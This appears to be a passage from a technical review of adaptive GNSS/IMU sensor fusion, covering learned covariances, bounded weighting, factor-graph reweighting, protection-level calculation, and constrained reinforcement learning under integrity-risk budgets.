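Most adaptive filters keep the gain formula fixed and adjust the measurement covariance R. In a learned-covariance filter, a network typically takes inputs such as signal strength and outputs the logarithm of a variance, so the variance is always positive. Training commonly minimizes the average of log S + ν²/S, where ν is the innovation and S is its predicted variance. For any given input, this average is smallest when S equals the mean squared innovation.

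That fits typical errors well but barely accounts for rare ones. Sensor A has a noise variance of 0.25 m², and its 10 m faults, which occur with probability 0.0001, add only 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 m² to its mean squared error. Unless some input reveals the fault, a perfectly trained network would estimate A's standard deviation as 0.51 m instead of 0.50 m.

An output that is too small does more damage, because the same covariance is used to compute both the sensor's weight and the protection level. Suppose the network gives sensor A a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Its weight rises from 0.80 to 0.99, and the stated standard deviation of the fused estimate falls to 0.10 m. Ignoring faults, the protection level for a risk of 10⁻⁷ is 5.33 times that, or 0.53 m. But the fused estimate's actual standard deviation is 0.50 m, so the error exceeds this protection level 28% of the time.

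Very large values carry a smaller risk. If the network raises A's standard deviation to 5 m, a 10 m fault produces d² = 3.8 instead of 80, so a monitor with a threshold of 25 no longer detects it. The fault moves the estimate by only 0.38 m while the covariance stays large.

The remedy is to keep two covariances. The policy sets an estimating covariance Rₑ, which determines the gain K. A separate bounding covariance R_b, which the policy cannot reduce, determines the protection level. The designer chooses R_b as part of an overbound, a simple error distribution from which the calculated risk is never lower than the true risk. After each update, the system calculates a bounding covariance for the estimate:

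P_b = (I − K H) P_b⁻ (I − K H)ᵀ + K R_b Kᵀ.

The prediction P_b⁻ uses a bounding process covariance in the same way. The longer formula is valid for any gain, whereas the shorter one, P = (I − K H) P⁻, is correct only when K is the optimal gain for the stated covariances. In the example, the longer formula gives a noise-only protection level of 2.64 m for the bad weight of 0.99. Adding the fault hypothesis raises this to 11.4 m, which is above the alert limit, so the system withdraws. The bad output now reduces availability, and the user gets a warning.

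The formula assumes that the gain does not depend on the noise in the current readings, which is false for a policy driven by innovations. Suppose the policy lowers A's weight to 0.27 whenever the sensors disagree by 4 m. If there is no fault, the disagreement probably comes from B, the noisier sensor, and the expected error is then 2.1 m instead of zero. The bound must also cover such cases.

R_b also has a price. A fixed worst-case value makes the protection level large even in good conditions, so designers want to adapt it too. Any rule for reducing it then needs its own validation. (Wasserstein-robust filters, which belong to the later discussion of changing conditions, instead choose a covariance for the worst distribution within a stated distance of a nominal one.)

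*Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a stated covariance can be from the truth. The system combines satellite signals with an inertial unit, and a hand-written rule sets each satellite's variance from its signal strength and its height above the horizon. On a 21.8 km drive in Hong Kong, 79.2% of horizontal errors exceeded three stated standard deviations. For Gaussian errors with the stated covariance, the share would be at most 0.27%.

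The probable cause is a slowly changing error common to many readings, such as leftover atmospheric delay. The filter treats errors at different times as independent, so its stated uncertainty shrinks as it averages more readings, but averaging doesn't remove the common error. The average error to the north was 7.2 m.

Hu and colleagues use the same variances for estimating and bounding, but add an allowance for up to 2 m of bias per satellite to the protection level only. At one moment, the horizontal error was 9.996 m, while a bound calculated from the covariance alone was 9.974 m and the full bound, which also covers satellite faults, was 10.434 m. The 2 cm violation is smaller than the uncertainty of the reference position, so it doesn't prove that the covariance-only bound failed, but that bound clearly had no margin left. Using the full bound instead reduced horizontal availability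 at a 15 m alert limit from 93.0% to 87.7%. The 2 m allowance was fixed for the study, and another route or day might need more.

### Weights that keep the estimate between the sensors

Schmidt and colleagues let the network control only the weights and a small offset. Their method, Safe Adaptive Sensor Fusion, combines five estimates of a car's movement. Three come from matching radar or camera detections to a detailed map, one from a satellite receiver, and one from odometry (inertial sensors and wheel counters). The network's inputs describe the driving situation: speed, accelerations, turning rate, and the numbers of lanes and vehicles the car has detected. The inputs do not include the five estimates.

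For each source s, the network outputs a score tₛ, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

ωₛ = exp(tₛ) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ).

In each direction, the fused value is p̂ = Σₛ ωₛ bₛ + ρ, where bₛ is the estimate from source s, ωₛ is its weight, and ρ is a limited offset that corrects constant errors. The weights are positive and sum to one, so without the offset, p̂ always lies between the lowest and highest source estimates, whatever the input.

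Controlling the weights also simplifies training. The loss depends only on the current estimates and the true value, so the network can learn from recorded data. Schmidt and colleagues consider a learned covariance less practical because it affects the filter's later predictions, so training would have to run the filter in a closed loop.

They recorded ten sessions during three drives, covering 11 km of German motorway, with a high-precision satellite receiver as the reference. They used 70% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

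In the direction of travel, the version with the offset had the lowest mean squared error of all the methods, followed by the version without it. Both beat linear regression, a random forest and a conventional neural network, none of which had bounded outputs. They also beat fixed weights, which suggests that the driving situation contained useful information. In one recording, the satellite receiver's score fell during strong acceleration. The results varied noticeably between runs, and the paper suggests that more data would help. The Kalman filter in the comparison was simplified and relied on the uncertainties the sensors reported.

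The three unbounded methods were more accurate laterally than the bounded ones. The version with the offset was still the best of the bounded methods, but only slightly better than fixed weights. The bound may have limited lateral accuracy. If every source places the car too far to the left, no weighted average can reach the true position, and a constant offset corrects only the constant part of the error. On the data used for fitting, the fused lateral error had a standard deviation of 0.32 m, compared with 0.44 m for the best single source.

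These results provide little evidence about rare failures. Schmidt and colleagues removed outliers before fitting because the dataset was small. The weather hardly varied, and they report no test on a drive left out of training. They also express the estimates as movements since the previous step, so small errors could accumulate in a system that adds the estimates up.

The safety claim rests on the interval, which holds for unfamiliar inputs as a matter of arithmetic. But the interval is a statement about the sources, and integrity concerns the true position p. Since the weights sum to one:

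|p̂ − p| ≤ maxₛ |bₛ − p| + |ρ|.

The fused error is therefore no larger than the error of the worst source plus the offset. If one source is wrong by 10 m, the interval stretches to include that source's value, and a bad output can place the estimate close to it. Schmidt and colleagues assume that each source already meets its own safety guarantee, and they leave sensor failures aside. The method bounds the position error only under that assumption.

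In the two-sensor example, softmax allows any weight between 0 and 1, but the budget requires a weight between about 0.06 and 0.27. A designer can build a narrower range into the output. If t is the network's score, the rule

w = 0.10 + 0.15 / (1 + exp(−t))

keeps the weight on sensor A between 0.10 and 0.25. The fused error changes along a straight line as w changes, so if its size exceeds 5 m anywhere in this range, it also exceeds 5 m at one of the ends. The integrity risk is therefore at most the sum of the risks at the two ends. These are 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ and 5.0 × 10⁻⁸, which together fit within the budget of 10⁻⁷.

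This guarantee holds for every network and every input, even when the weights depend on the noise in the current readings, but it relies on the assumed fault size and probability. Adaptation brings no benefit in this example, because the sensors' quality never varies and a fixed weight of 0.27 is more accurate than any weight in the range. An adjustable range is worthwhile only if the policy can observe changes in sensor quality.

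### Giving up a little accuracy for a lower integrity risk

The safe range above applies to one pair of sensors. A satellite receiver needs new weights as the satellites move across the sky. Joerger and colleagues designed estimators that calculate these weights for each arrangement of satellites, which is a hand-written adaptation policy in this report's terms.

Their method starts from the least-squares estimate, the most accurate one without faults, and adds a correction:

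x̂ = s₀ᵀz + βᵀQz.

Here z contains the measurements, each scaled to have a noise variance of 1, and s₀ contains the least-squares coefficients. The matrix Q satisfies Q H = 0, where H describes how the measurements depend on the unknown position and clock error. The true position and clock error therefore cancel out of Qz, leaving only noise and faults. Qz measures how inconsistent the satellite measurements are with one another, and the vector β sets how strongly the estimate responds to that inconsistency.

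When there is no fault, the estimate is correct on average for any β. Its variance is σ₀² + |β|², where σ₀² is the least-squares variance. The two terms add because the least-squares error is independent of the disagreement.

The same structure appears in the two-sensor example. The disagreement is the difference between the readings, so the correction changes A's weight from 0.8 to 0.8 + b. The variance becomes 0.2 + 1.25b², and a 10 m fault in A shifts the estimate by 8 + 10b metres. Near b = 0 the variance hardly changes, while the effect of the fault falls steadily as b decreases. Lowering the weight from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the fault's effect by an eighth and raises the standard deviation by only 3%, but each further reduction of the same size raises the standard deviation by more.

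With a monitor, β also affects how the position error relates to the monitor's test statistic. Each satellite has a slope, the position error that its fault causes per unit of test statistic. A fault in a satellite with a steep slope can cause a large error before the monitor detects it. A suitable β reduces the steepest slope. It can also correlate the position error with the test statistic, so that large errors tend to coincide with readings that trigger an alert.

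Both effects contributed to the lower integrity risk in the earlier six-satellite example. The search reduced the slope for satellite 4, which had been the steepest. It made the slope for satellite 2 steeper, but the new correlation kept most large errors from that satellite detectable.

The faster method points β against the steepest slope and searches only for its length. This works well for most satellite arrangements, but it loses some of the benefit when two satellites have almost equally steep slopes, because the best direction then lies between them. In the worldwide simulation, a full search over all directions averaged 97.4% availability, only slightly more than the faster method's 96.7%. Both figures use a fast bound on the integrity risk. The full search took 20 times as long as conventional processing, which needed 0.8 milliseconds per arrangement.

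The designer can cap the loss of accuracy in advance. Joerger and colleagues suggest limiting β so that twice the estimator's standard deviation stays within the accuracy requirement. In the six-satellite example, the standard deviation is 2.02 m. Twice that is 4.04 m, just over the 4 m required for LPV-200, so the search would have to stop slightly earlier.

The search includes β = 0, so the calculated integrity risk is never higher than with least squares. Because β depends on the satellites' positions and the assumed probabilities, the receiver can calculate it without using the current measurements. This avoids the dependence between gain and noise that complicates the bound for innovation-driven policies.

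### Reweighting satellites inside a factor graph

City streets are harder because buildings block or reflect many signals at once. Excluding every suspect satellite may leave too few, or leave only satellites in similar directions, which magnifies the remaining errors. Xia, Wen and Hsu (2024), in *Integrity-Constrained Factor Graph Optimization for GNSS Positioning in Urban Canyons*, reduce the weight of suspect signals gradually instead of removing them.

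Their method uses a factor graph, which represents an estimation problem as a network of unknowns and conditions. The unknowns are the receiver's positions and clock errors at successive moments. Each condition, or factor, adds a squared mismatch to a total, and a solver searches for the values that minimize that total. Unlike a standard Kalman filter, the solver can revise earlier positions when new readings arrive.

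Each satellite reading has a switch variable s between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reading's mismatch. A value of 1 accepts the reading in full and 0 removes it. Because the mismatch is squared, the reading's weight is proportional to s², so setting s to 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the sensor's standard deviation. The solver chooses the switches together with the positions.

With only the reading factors, setting every switch to 0 would make the objective zero. A second group of factors prevents this by adding a penalty of (1 − s)²/σₚ² for each switch s that moves away from 1, where σₚ is adjustable. A third group penalizes sudden changes in each satellite's switch.

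If r is a reading's mismatch in standard deviations, and everything else stays fixed, the first two terms are s²r² + (1 − s)²/σₚ². Their sum is smallest at:

s = 1 / (1 + σₚ²r²).

With σₚ = 1, an ordinary mismatch of one standard deviation already halves the switch and cuts the reading's weight to a quarter. This helps explain why switches alone were so aggressive in the experiments.

One more factor represents the integrity constraint. The solver computes a statistic ψ, the square root of the sum of all squared mismatches after switching. A chi-square test, which compares such a sum with the range expected from noise, provides a threshold T for a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁴. The constraint requires only ψ ≤ T, but the factor adds a penalty proportional to (ψ − T)², which pulls ψ towards T from below as well as from above.

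Xia and colleagues also tried a version that penalizes ψ only when it exceeds T, as an inequality constraint would. It made almost no difference, because the switches had already brought ψ below T. The two-sided factor helps by pulling ψ back up, which stops the switches from discarding too much information. It improves the weighting but does not enforce a limit on integrity risk.

After solving, the system calculates a horizontal protection level:

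HPL = slope × T* + 3σ_h.

The slope is that of the satellite whose fault causes the most horizontal error per unit of test statistic, T* is the threshold for a single moment, and σ_h is the horizontal standard deviation after reweighting. The formula assumes at most one remaining fault. A one-dimensional Gaussian error exceeds three standard deviations with probability 0.27%, and reducing that probability to 10⁻⁷ requires a multiplier of 5.33. The single-fault assumption and the multiplier of three are both weak for a city, where several signals are often wrong at once.

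Xia and colleagues tested the method on two recorded drives in Hong Kong. "Bounded" in the table is the share of positions whose error did not exceed the protection level.

| Method | Medium: mean error | Medium: mean HPL | Medium: bounded | Harsh: mean error | Harsh: mean HPL | Harsh: bounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate positions, with faulty satellites excluded | 9.72 m | 49.37 m | 97.93% | 15.07 m | 70.84 m | 97.78% |
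| Factor graph without switches | 11.90 m | 49.23 m | 97.93% | 15.63 m | 54.49 m | 89.66% |
| Factor graph with switches | 10.35 m | 165.61 m | 100% | 14.67 m | 166.04 m | 100% |
| Factor graph with switches and chi-square factor | 9.01 m | 74.45 m | 100% | 15.96 m | 95.71 m | 99.68% |

On the medium route, the full method was the most accurate, and its protection level was less than half the level with switches alone. On the harsh route, it was slightly less accurate than a factor graph without switches. When most of the signals had reflected off buildings, the solver sometimes found a group of satellites whose measurements were consistent with each other but gave a wrong position. The chi-square test measures consistency, so it cannot detect such an error.

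The shares of positions within their bounds fall far short of aviation's standard. At 99.68%, about 3 positions in 1,000 broke the bound. The percentages for the medium route are consistent with 242 positions, and a run of that length without a violation cannot rule out a failure rate of 1%. The protection levels are also too large for most driving. Their mean of 74 m is about 130 times the 0.57 m lateral alert limit that Reid and colleagues derived for freeways.

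Because s cannot exceed 1, the policy can increase a sensor's standard deviation but never reduce it below the original value, and the noise term in the protection level can only grow. If the original value is large enough, this prevents the failure in the earlier example, where the network reduced sensor A's standard deviation to 0.1 m.

The setting σₚ can still cause a less obvious form of the same problem. On the harsh route, lowering σₚ from 1.0 to 0.5 kept the switches closer to 1. Among the positions that met a very loose alert limit of 350 m, the mean error fell from 15.29 m to 12.67 m and the mean protection level from 76.07 m to 58.46 m. But the share of errors above the protection level rose from 0.33% to 1.29%. A designer who tuned the system for accuracy and small protection levels would therefore choose 0.5, even though errors exceed the protection level about four times as often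 at that setting.

In *Unified Fault Detection, Exclusion, and Integrity Monitoring*, Wen proposes including the protection level in the objective function. The solver would minimise the sum of the weighted mismatches, a penalty for reducing weights and λ times a smoothed protection level. Wen argues that conventional reweighting depends only on the mismatches, so it may discard a satellite whose reading is only slightly suspect but whose direction is essential for a small protection level.

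The proposal has to deal with the fact that the same covariance-based weights determine both the estimate and its bound. In Wen's formula, multiplying every weight by four halves every protection level. The penalty therefore rewards higher weights across all sensors, and may restore weight to a reading that the mismatch term had correctly down-weighted. Capping each weight at 1 limits this effect, but the cap is only as sound as the original covariances. A separate bounding covariance would remove the incentive to shrink the bound by overstating sensor accuracy, while still letting the penalty favour weights that make the estimate less sensitive to faults.

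### Protection levels that account for earlier readings

The bound of Xia and colleagues uses readings from a single moment, although the factor graph's estimate also depends on earlier ones. Hu and colleagues calculate the protection level from the full estimate. Their system keeps a 15-second window of readings in the graph and summarizes older information in a prior. For each fault hypothesis, it calculates how far the current position would move, and how uncertain it would become, without the suspect satellites' current readings. This doesn't require solving the whole graph again, and the complete protection-level calculation averaged about 4 milliseconds.

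The hypotheses include faults in single satellites and in whole constellations, and all pairs of these faults. If only single faults were monitored, the unmonitored combinations would use an average of 88% of the total risk budget of 10⁻⁷. Monitoring pairs as well reduces the probability of the remaining unmonitored combinations to about 10⁻¹¹.

On the main drive, the error never exceeded any of the 1,310 valid protection levels, and the mean horizontal protection level was 12.9 m. In a second test among tall buildings, the error also stayed within all 1,241 valid protection levels, but the mean horizontal level was 26.0 m. With a 15 m alert limit, the system was available only 21% of the time. Errors were so similar from one second to the next that each set of results contained only 9 to 44 effectively independent samples. Hu and colleagues conclude that their tests check consistency and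 fall far short of validating a risk of 10⁻⁷.

One experiment with deliberate faults added 30 m to one satellite's reading and subtracted 30 m from another's. The test statistic reached only 97% of its threshold, so the monitor raised no alert, but the protection level of 14.1 m still bounded the horizontal error of 9.6 m.

The risk calculation still has two gaps. Before computing the protection level, the system removes readings that fail preliminary tests, but the calculation does not account for the chance that it removes the wrong ones. The second gap arises because smoothing relies on earlier readings for its accuracy. If a satellite's fault began ten seconds ago, removing only its current reading leaves the earlier faulty readings in the window, and possibly in the prior. The comparison estimate is then wrong too, so the difference between the two estimates understates the fault. A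 slow fault growing at 2 m per second caused no violation in one test, but Hu and colleagues say that a full solution would have to remove all of the suspect satellite's readings from the window and bound whatever remains in the prior.

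## Training a policy under a risk constraint

Bounds built into the fusion rule limit the policy to a range of settings, and training determines which one it picks in each situation. If an output affects only the current estimate, as with the weights of Schmidt and colleagues, supervised learning is enough. But many filter settings also affect later estimates, because the filter carries their effect forward in P. Researchers therefore often treat adaptation as a sequence of decisions and use reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves through trial and error.

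Straka, Giraldo-Grueso and Zanetti (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Parameter Policies for Nonlinear Bayesian Filtering*, explain that looking ahead matters when a policy's choices affect the information the filter has later. Choosing only the reported estimate has no such effect, so the best choice at each step is also the best over the whole run. When the policy chooses a filter parameter, however, accepting a slightly worse estimate now may lead to much better ones later.

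### Adaptation as a constrained decision process

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) for sensor fusion, one step is one filter update. It has four main parts:

- Observation: what the system can measure, such as signal strength, recent innovations and the filter's own covariance.
- Action: the adjustable quantities, such as a factor that multiplies the measurement covariance R.
- Reward: accuracy, for example minus the squared position error.
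- Cost: 1 the first time in an operation that a hazardous error goes unannounced, and 0 at every other step.

Hazardous error is defined as it is for integrity risk, and Yan and colleagues count it only when the system has declared its position available. If only the first such event incurs a cost and there is no discounting, the expected total cost equals the integrity risk. The simulator also needs a timer, because an excessive error incurs the cost only if the system fails to warn the user within the time to alert, for example 6 seconds.

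Training includes the continuity requirement either as a second constraint with its own limit or as a penalty for time out of service. Without it, the best policy would be to take the system out of service immediately.

Both the reward and the cost depend on the true error, which is available only in training. A simulator generates the true position, and on real roads a better instrument can supply it. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *An End-to-End Learning-Based Multi-Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Vehicle Localization*, computed reference positions from a lidar that their fusion network does not use. *RL-AKF* (2020), a method for tuning a car's Kalman filter, uses highly accurate satellite fixes that the receiver can obtain only in good conditions. Saad Saoud and colleagues use independent ground truth only offline, to calibrate and audit their proposed tunnel system.

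In operation, the policy has to act without this information, so the problem is partially observed. In the two-sensor example, a 4 m disagreement could come from noise in sensor B or from a smaller fault in sensor A, and the readings at that moment may be the same in both cases. The policy should in theory act on its belief, the probability distribution of everything hidden given all past readings, but in practice it receives a summary. Straka and colleagues use the predicted state, two measures of the size of its covariance, the current reading and the innovation. Every innovation may stay small while a bias grows slowly, so a policy that has to detect such a bias also needs some memory of earlier innovations.

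Many reinforcement learning methods train two networks, an actor that chooses the action and a critic that predicts future reward or cost. The critic is needed only during training, so it can receive the true error as an input while the actor, which is the policy, does not.

Straka and colleagues compute the training loss from innovations rather than ground truth, which makes training data easy to collect. However, this does not protect against a bias already present in the filter's estimate. After the estimate has followed a faulty sensor for several seconds, it agrees with that sensor, so the innovation is small even though the error is large.

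### The Lagrangian method

Let V(π) be the expected total reward of policy π and R(π) its integrity risk. The Lagrangian combines them:

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ(R(π) − R_max).

The multiplier λ is the charge for risk. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Policy step: run the policy on a batch of operations, then change its parameters to increase L while λ stays fixed.
2. Multiplier step: measure the risk R̂ in the batch and set λ ← max(0, λ + η(R̂ − R_max)), where η is the step size.

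The multiplier never becomes negative, because a negative value would reward risk.

Very small budgets make η hard to choose, even if the risk is known exactly. In the two-sensor example, the right λ is about 400,000 m². Suppose η is 10⁹ m², λ starts at zero, and each policy step finds the best weight for the current λ. The first weight is 0.8, with a risk of 10⁻⁴, so λ rises to about 100,000. The weight then falls to 0.31, where the risk is still 3.7 times the budget, but the next update adds only about 270 to λ. With η ten times larger, λ jumps to 1,000,000 and the weight drops to 0.24. This is lower than the budget requires, and λ falls by less than 600 per update. Comparing the logarithms of risk and budget would make the steps more even, but a batch without a hazardous error has a measured risk of zero, which has no logarithm.

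The two updates can also make the policy oscillate. Suppose performance rises steadily with a setting u, and the constraint is u ≤ 0. With small steps, u changes at the rate 1 − λ and λ changes at the rate u. Together these give u″ = −u, so u oscillates around the limit indefinitely and violates the constraint for half of every cycle. This happens because λ adds up past violations, so it is still high when the policy has become safe and still low when the policy becomes unsafe again.

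PID-Lagrangian methods borrow a remedy from control engineering, the proportional–integral–derivative controller. With e as the measured cost minus its limit, they set:

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I Σe + K_D Δe).

The sum Σe is the ordinary Lagrangian update. The proportional term K_P e responds immediately to the current violation, and the derivative term K_D Δe raises the multiplier while the cost is still increasing. In the simple model, adding only the proportional term changes the equation to u″ + K_P u′ + K_I u = 0, so the swings die out. This improves the path to the solution, but policies along it may still exceed the limit. The added terms also respond to noise in the measured cost.

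Under certain conditions, the Lagrangian problem has the same optimal value as the constrained problem:

max V(π) subject to R(π) ≤ R_max = min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of L(π, λ).

Constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) have zero duality gap because the expected totals of the reward and the constrained quantity are both linear in how often the policy visits each state-action pair. Choosing randomly between two policies at the start mixes their visit frequencies, so the achievable frequencies form a convex set and the constrained problem becomes a linear program.

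The result requires bounded rewards and costs, so a designer would have to cap the squared error. At least one policy's risk must be strictly below the budget. The search must cover every policy, including randomized ones, and the policy must take the full state or the complete belief as input. A real network can represent only some policies, so a gap may remain.

Even without a gap, the network at the end of training may exceed the risk limit. In the two-sensor example with a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the best solution uses a weight of 0.8 on 37.5% of approaches and 0.45 on the rest. Its mean variance is 0.30 m², compared with 0.31 m² for a constant weight of 0.5. At the matching λ of about 1,900 m², weights of 0.8 and 0.45 score equally well, so training may end with a network that uses 0.8 on every approach, at twice the permitted risk.

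A single λ also allows risk to be averaged across conditions, which aviation normally rejects. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network to set a separate multiplier for each state of a car on a motorway. The multiplier should be zero where the constraint has no effect, finite at the boundary of the safe region, and infinite where no action is safe. In fusion, a multiplier that depends on signal quality could penalize risk more heavily in the conditions where the policy exceeds the budget, but the network would still have to learn the right multiplier for rare conditions.

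### Limiting the violation in each update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO, 2017) includes the constraint in every policy update. It approximates the reward and the cost as linear functions of the change in the network's parameters, then picks the change that most improves the reward while keeping the approximate cost within its limit. The new policy must also stay inside a trust region, where the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities is at most δ. If no change in this region can satisfy the cost limit, CPO takes a step chosen only to reduce the cost.

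Because the approximation is imperfect, a new policy can still exceed the limit d. CPO's theory bounds its expected discounted cost J_c by:

J_c(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γα / (1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor. Following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards changes the expected future cost, and α is the largest size of that change in any state.

This bound has little value at navigation budgets. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and an α of only 10⁻⁴, the permitted excess is 0.14, or 1.4 million times a budget of 10⁻⁷. Reducing the excess to 10⁻⁷ would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the policy would hardly change. The bound also assumes the costs are known exactly, but they have to be estimated from samples during training.

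*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the CPO paper among CMDP methods that ensure safety only once training has converged. Its own method aims to keep every trial policy within the cost limit. It samples many versions of the system's dynamics that are plausible given the data and accepts only policies that meet a tightened limit in all of them.

The guarantee holds with high probability if the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, and the prior model differs from the true dynamics by no more than a known amount. The designer must also know at least one policy that meets the limit with a margin under all the dynamics considered possible at the start. In the two-sensor example, a fixed weight of 0.165 could serve as that policy, because its risk is only 5.8 × 10⁻⁹. Sensor faults fit the noise assumption badly because they are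 sudden, large and often persistent.

The method also needs enough samples for at least one to be close to the truth. If each sample has a probability q of being close enough, a confidence of 1 − κ requires log κ / log(1 − q) samples. For q = 1%, that is 299 samples for 95% confidence and 1,604 for a κ of 10⁻⁷. The number of samples therefore grows slowly as κ shrinks, but the theoretical value of q shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples were enough in practice, in simulation and on robots.

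Safety during learning matters only if trial policies control a real system. A policy that learns from recordings or in simulation can fail during training without harming anyone, so only the final policy has to meet the risk budget. *RL-AKF* is closer to learning on a real system, because it sends newly learned settings back to a filter that is already in use.

### Estimating the tail and tracking the budget

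Li and colleagues train critics to predict the distribution of future reward as a set of quantiles, because the mean that an ordinary critic predicts hides rare losses. The average of the lowest quantiles gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which the actor learns to increase. They train several critics on different random subsets of the data and include a fixed random network in each to keep the critics from becoming identical. Disagreement between the critics then shows where data are scarce.

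A quantile critic helps with outcomes that occur in a few per cent of cases. With 100 equally spaced quantiles, the lowest represents the worst 1% of outcomes, and a fault with probability 10⁻⁴ makes up at most a hundredth of that group. Estimating the 10⁻⁷ quantile directly would require a finer division of the tail, and only about one sample in ten million would fall below it.

State augmentation takes a different approach and adds the remaining budget to the policy's observation. With a cost of 0 or 1 this is useless for integrity, because the first hazardous error would use ten million times the budget. The system can instead track the calculated risk:

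bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − pₜ, starting from b₀ = R_max.

Here pₜ is the probability of a hazardous error at step t, given the readings so far and the chosen action. If the balance never becomes negative on any run, the probability of at least one hazardous error is at most R_max, because this probability cannot exceed the expected sum of the pₜ.

A policy that takes the remaining balance as an input can save risk for difficult moments. Under the equal split described earlier, each of the 150 estimates in an approach may use 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the first 100 estimates use only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ each, then 8 × 10⁻⁸ remains, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for each of the last 50. Since the limit applies to every approach separately, a safe approach cannot compensate for a dangerous one. Training encourages the policy to stay within the balance but doesn't guarantee it, so the system must still check that it does. The check also depends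 on pₜ, which is only as accurate as the fault and noise models used to compute it.

### Planning under a failure limit

Reinforcement learning usually produces a policy that chooses each action immediately. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) instead combines a learned policy with a planner that simulates possible futures before each action. The method handles partially observed problems and takes the permitted failure probability as an input.

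A neural network takes the mean and standard deviation of the system's belief. It predicts which actions are promising, how much reward will follow, and the probability of failure before the end of the run. To train the failure output, the method labels each step of a run 1 if a failure occurs at that step or later, and 0 otherwise.

During planning, the estimated failure probability of an action is:

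p + δ(1 − p)p′.

The first term p is the immediate failure probability, p′ is the network's predicted failure probability for the rest of the run, and δ is now a discount on later failures. The formula treats immediate and later failures as independent, and it understates the total failure probability whenever δ is below 1. The planner averages these estimates over its simulated futures. It favours actions with high expected reward among those whose average is below a threshold.

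The threshold starts at the target Δ₀ and changes during planning. If an action's estimate is above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ₀), and otherwise it falls by ηΔ₀. The planner then uses the larger of the adapted threshold and the target, so adaptation can only loosen the limit. Further bounds on the threshold ensure that at least one action always passes.

Moss and colleagues tested the method on three problems: finding a location with sensors whose quality varies, avoiding aircraft collisions, and storing carbon dioxide underground. The table gives the share of 100 runs that failed.

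| Version | Localisation (target 0.01) | Collision avoidance (target 0.01) | CO₂ storage (target 0.05) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Learned policy without planning | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Planning without the network | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

A fixed threshold led to many more failures even though it is nominally stricter, probably because the planner sometimes found no action below the threshold and so had no sensible basis for choosing. In such cases, a fusion system could withdraw the service, because that action has no integrity risk.

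On the localisation problem, Moss and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier planner that subtracts a fixed penalty for failure. The new method achieved a better combination of reward and safety than the earlier planner did with any of the penalties they tried, which ranged from 10 to 1,000. Most of the benefit for fusion would come from keeping the limit separate from the reward.

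The method does not guarantee that the true failure probability stays below the target. The basic threshold rule makes the share of the network's estimates above a moving threshold approach Δ₀ over time, but it does not check whether those estimates are right. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that planning with approximations may cause deviations from the target. Their sample is also small, even for the targets they chose. With no failures in 100 runs, a failure rate of 3% is still just compatible with the data at 95% confidence.

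### The rare-event problem

All the methods above that learn cost from experience need failures in their data. If the risk is exactly at a budget of 10⁻⁷ per step, a batch of a million independent steps contains 0.1 failures on average, and about 90% of such batches contain none. After each batch without a failure, the Lagrangian method lowers λ and the policy moves towards higher risk. Most of the remaining batches contain one failure, which makes the measured risk ten times the budget, and λ jumps up.

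The average change in λ is zero when the risk equals the budget, so the method could still work with tiny step sizes and unlimited data. But measuring the risk to within about 10% requires around 100 failures, which means running a billion steps for every policy compared during training.

Gross violations of the risk budget are easy to detect during training. In the two-sensor example, a million steps at a weight of 0.8 contain about 100 faults, and nearly all of them cause a hazardous error. At a weight of 0.34, the risk is still more than nine times the budget, yet 39% of million-step batches contain no hazardous error. Training would therefore quickly move the weight away from 0.8, but it would be hard to distinguish 0.34 from the correct 0.27.

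Real training sets are often smaller. Straka and colleagues trained on 1,000 simulated runs of 150 or 500 steps, or at most 500,000 steps in total. Lin and colleagues used no more than 120 hours of driving. The expected number of failures in 120 hours is about one millionth at the limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour that Reid and colleagues derived for cars. A failure critic trained on such data would have only zeros as targets and could learn to predict zero everywhere. Li and colleagues raise a milder form of this problem for driving, where safety signals near the limit may be too sparse for Lagrangian and trust-region methods to learn well.

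#### A margin as the cost

The designer can replace the rare failure with a quantity that can be computed at every step. A natural choice is the amount by which the protection level exceeds the alert limit. In the two-sensor example, this is 4.38 m at a weight of 0.8, 1.73 m at 0.5, and zero at 0.27. The policy learns which way to adjust the weight without a hazardous error having to occur. Fischer and colleagues do something similar for cars, with a cost that is based on the distance to other vehicles and the speed of approach and applies before a crash occurs.

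A margin works only if the policy cannot shrink the bounding covariance, because training would otherwise lower the cost that way. The margin must also hold at each step in service, because a limit on its average would let many small protection levels offset a few excessive ones if negative margins counted toward the average. Saad Saoud and colleagues warn that a protection level remains only a candidate bound until tests establish its coverage and integrity risk. Optimising against an unvalidated bound may lead the policy to the conditions where the bound is wrong.

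#### Fault injection

Training can also simulate each fault deliberately and multiply the resulting failure rate by the fault's prior probability. In the two-sensor example, the policy may fail in at most one of every thousand faulted runs. Getting the 100 failures needed to measure the failure rate to within about 10% therefore takes about 100,000 faulted runs, instead of a billion ordinary runs.

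This assumes that the list of faults is complete and the priors are right. The simulated faults must also cover the sizes and durations that are hardest to detect. A policy trained only on sudden 10 m jumps may learn to recognise jumps but still follow a slow drift. Fault injection does not help with the fault-free hypothesis.

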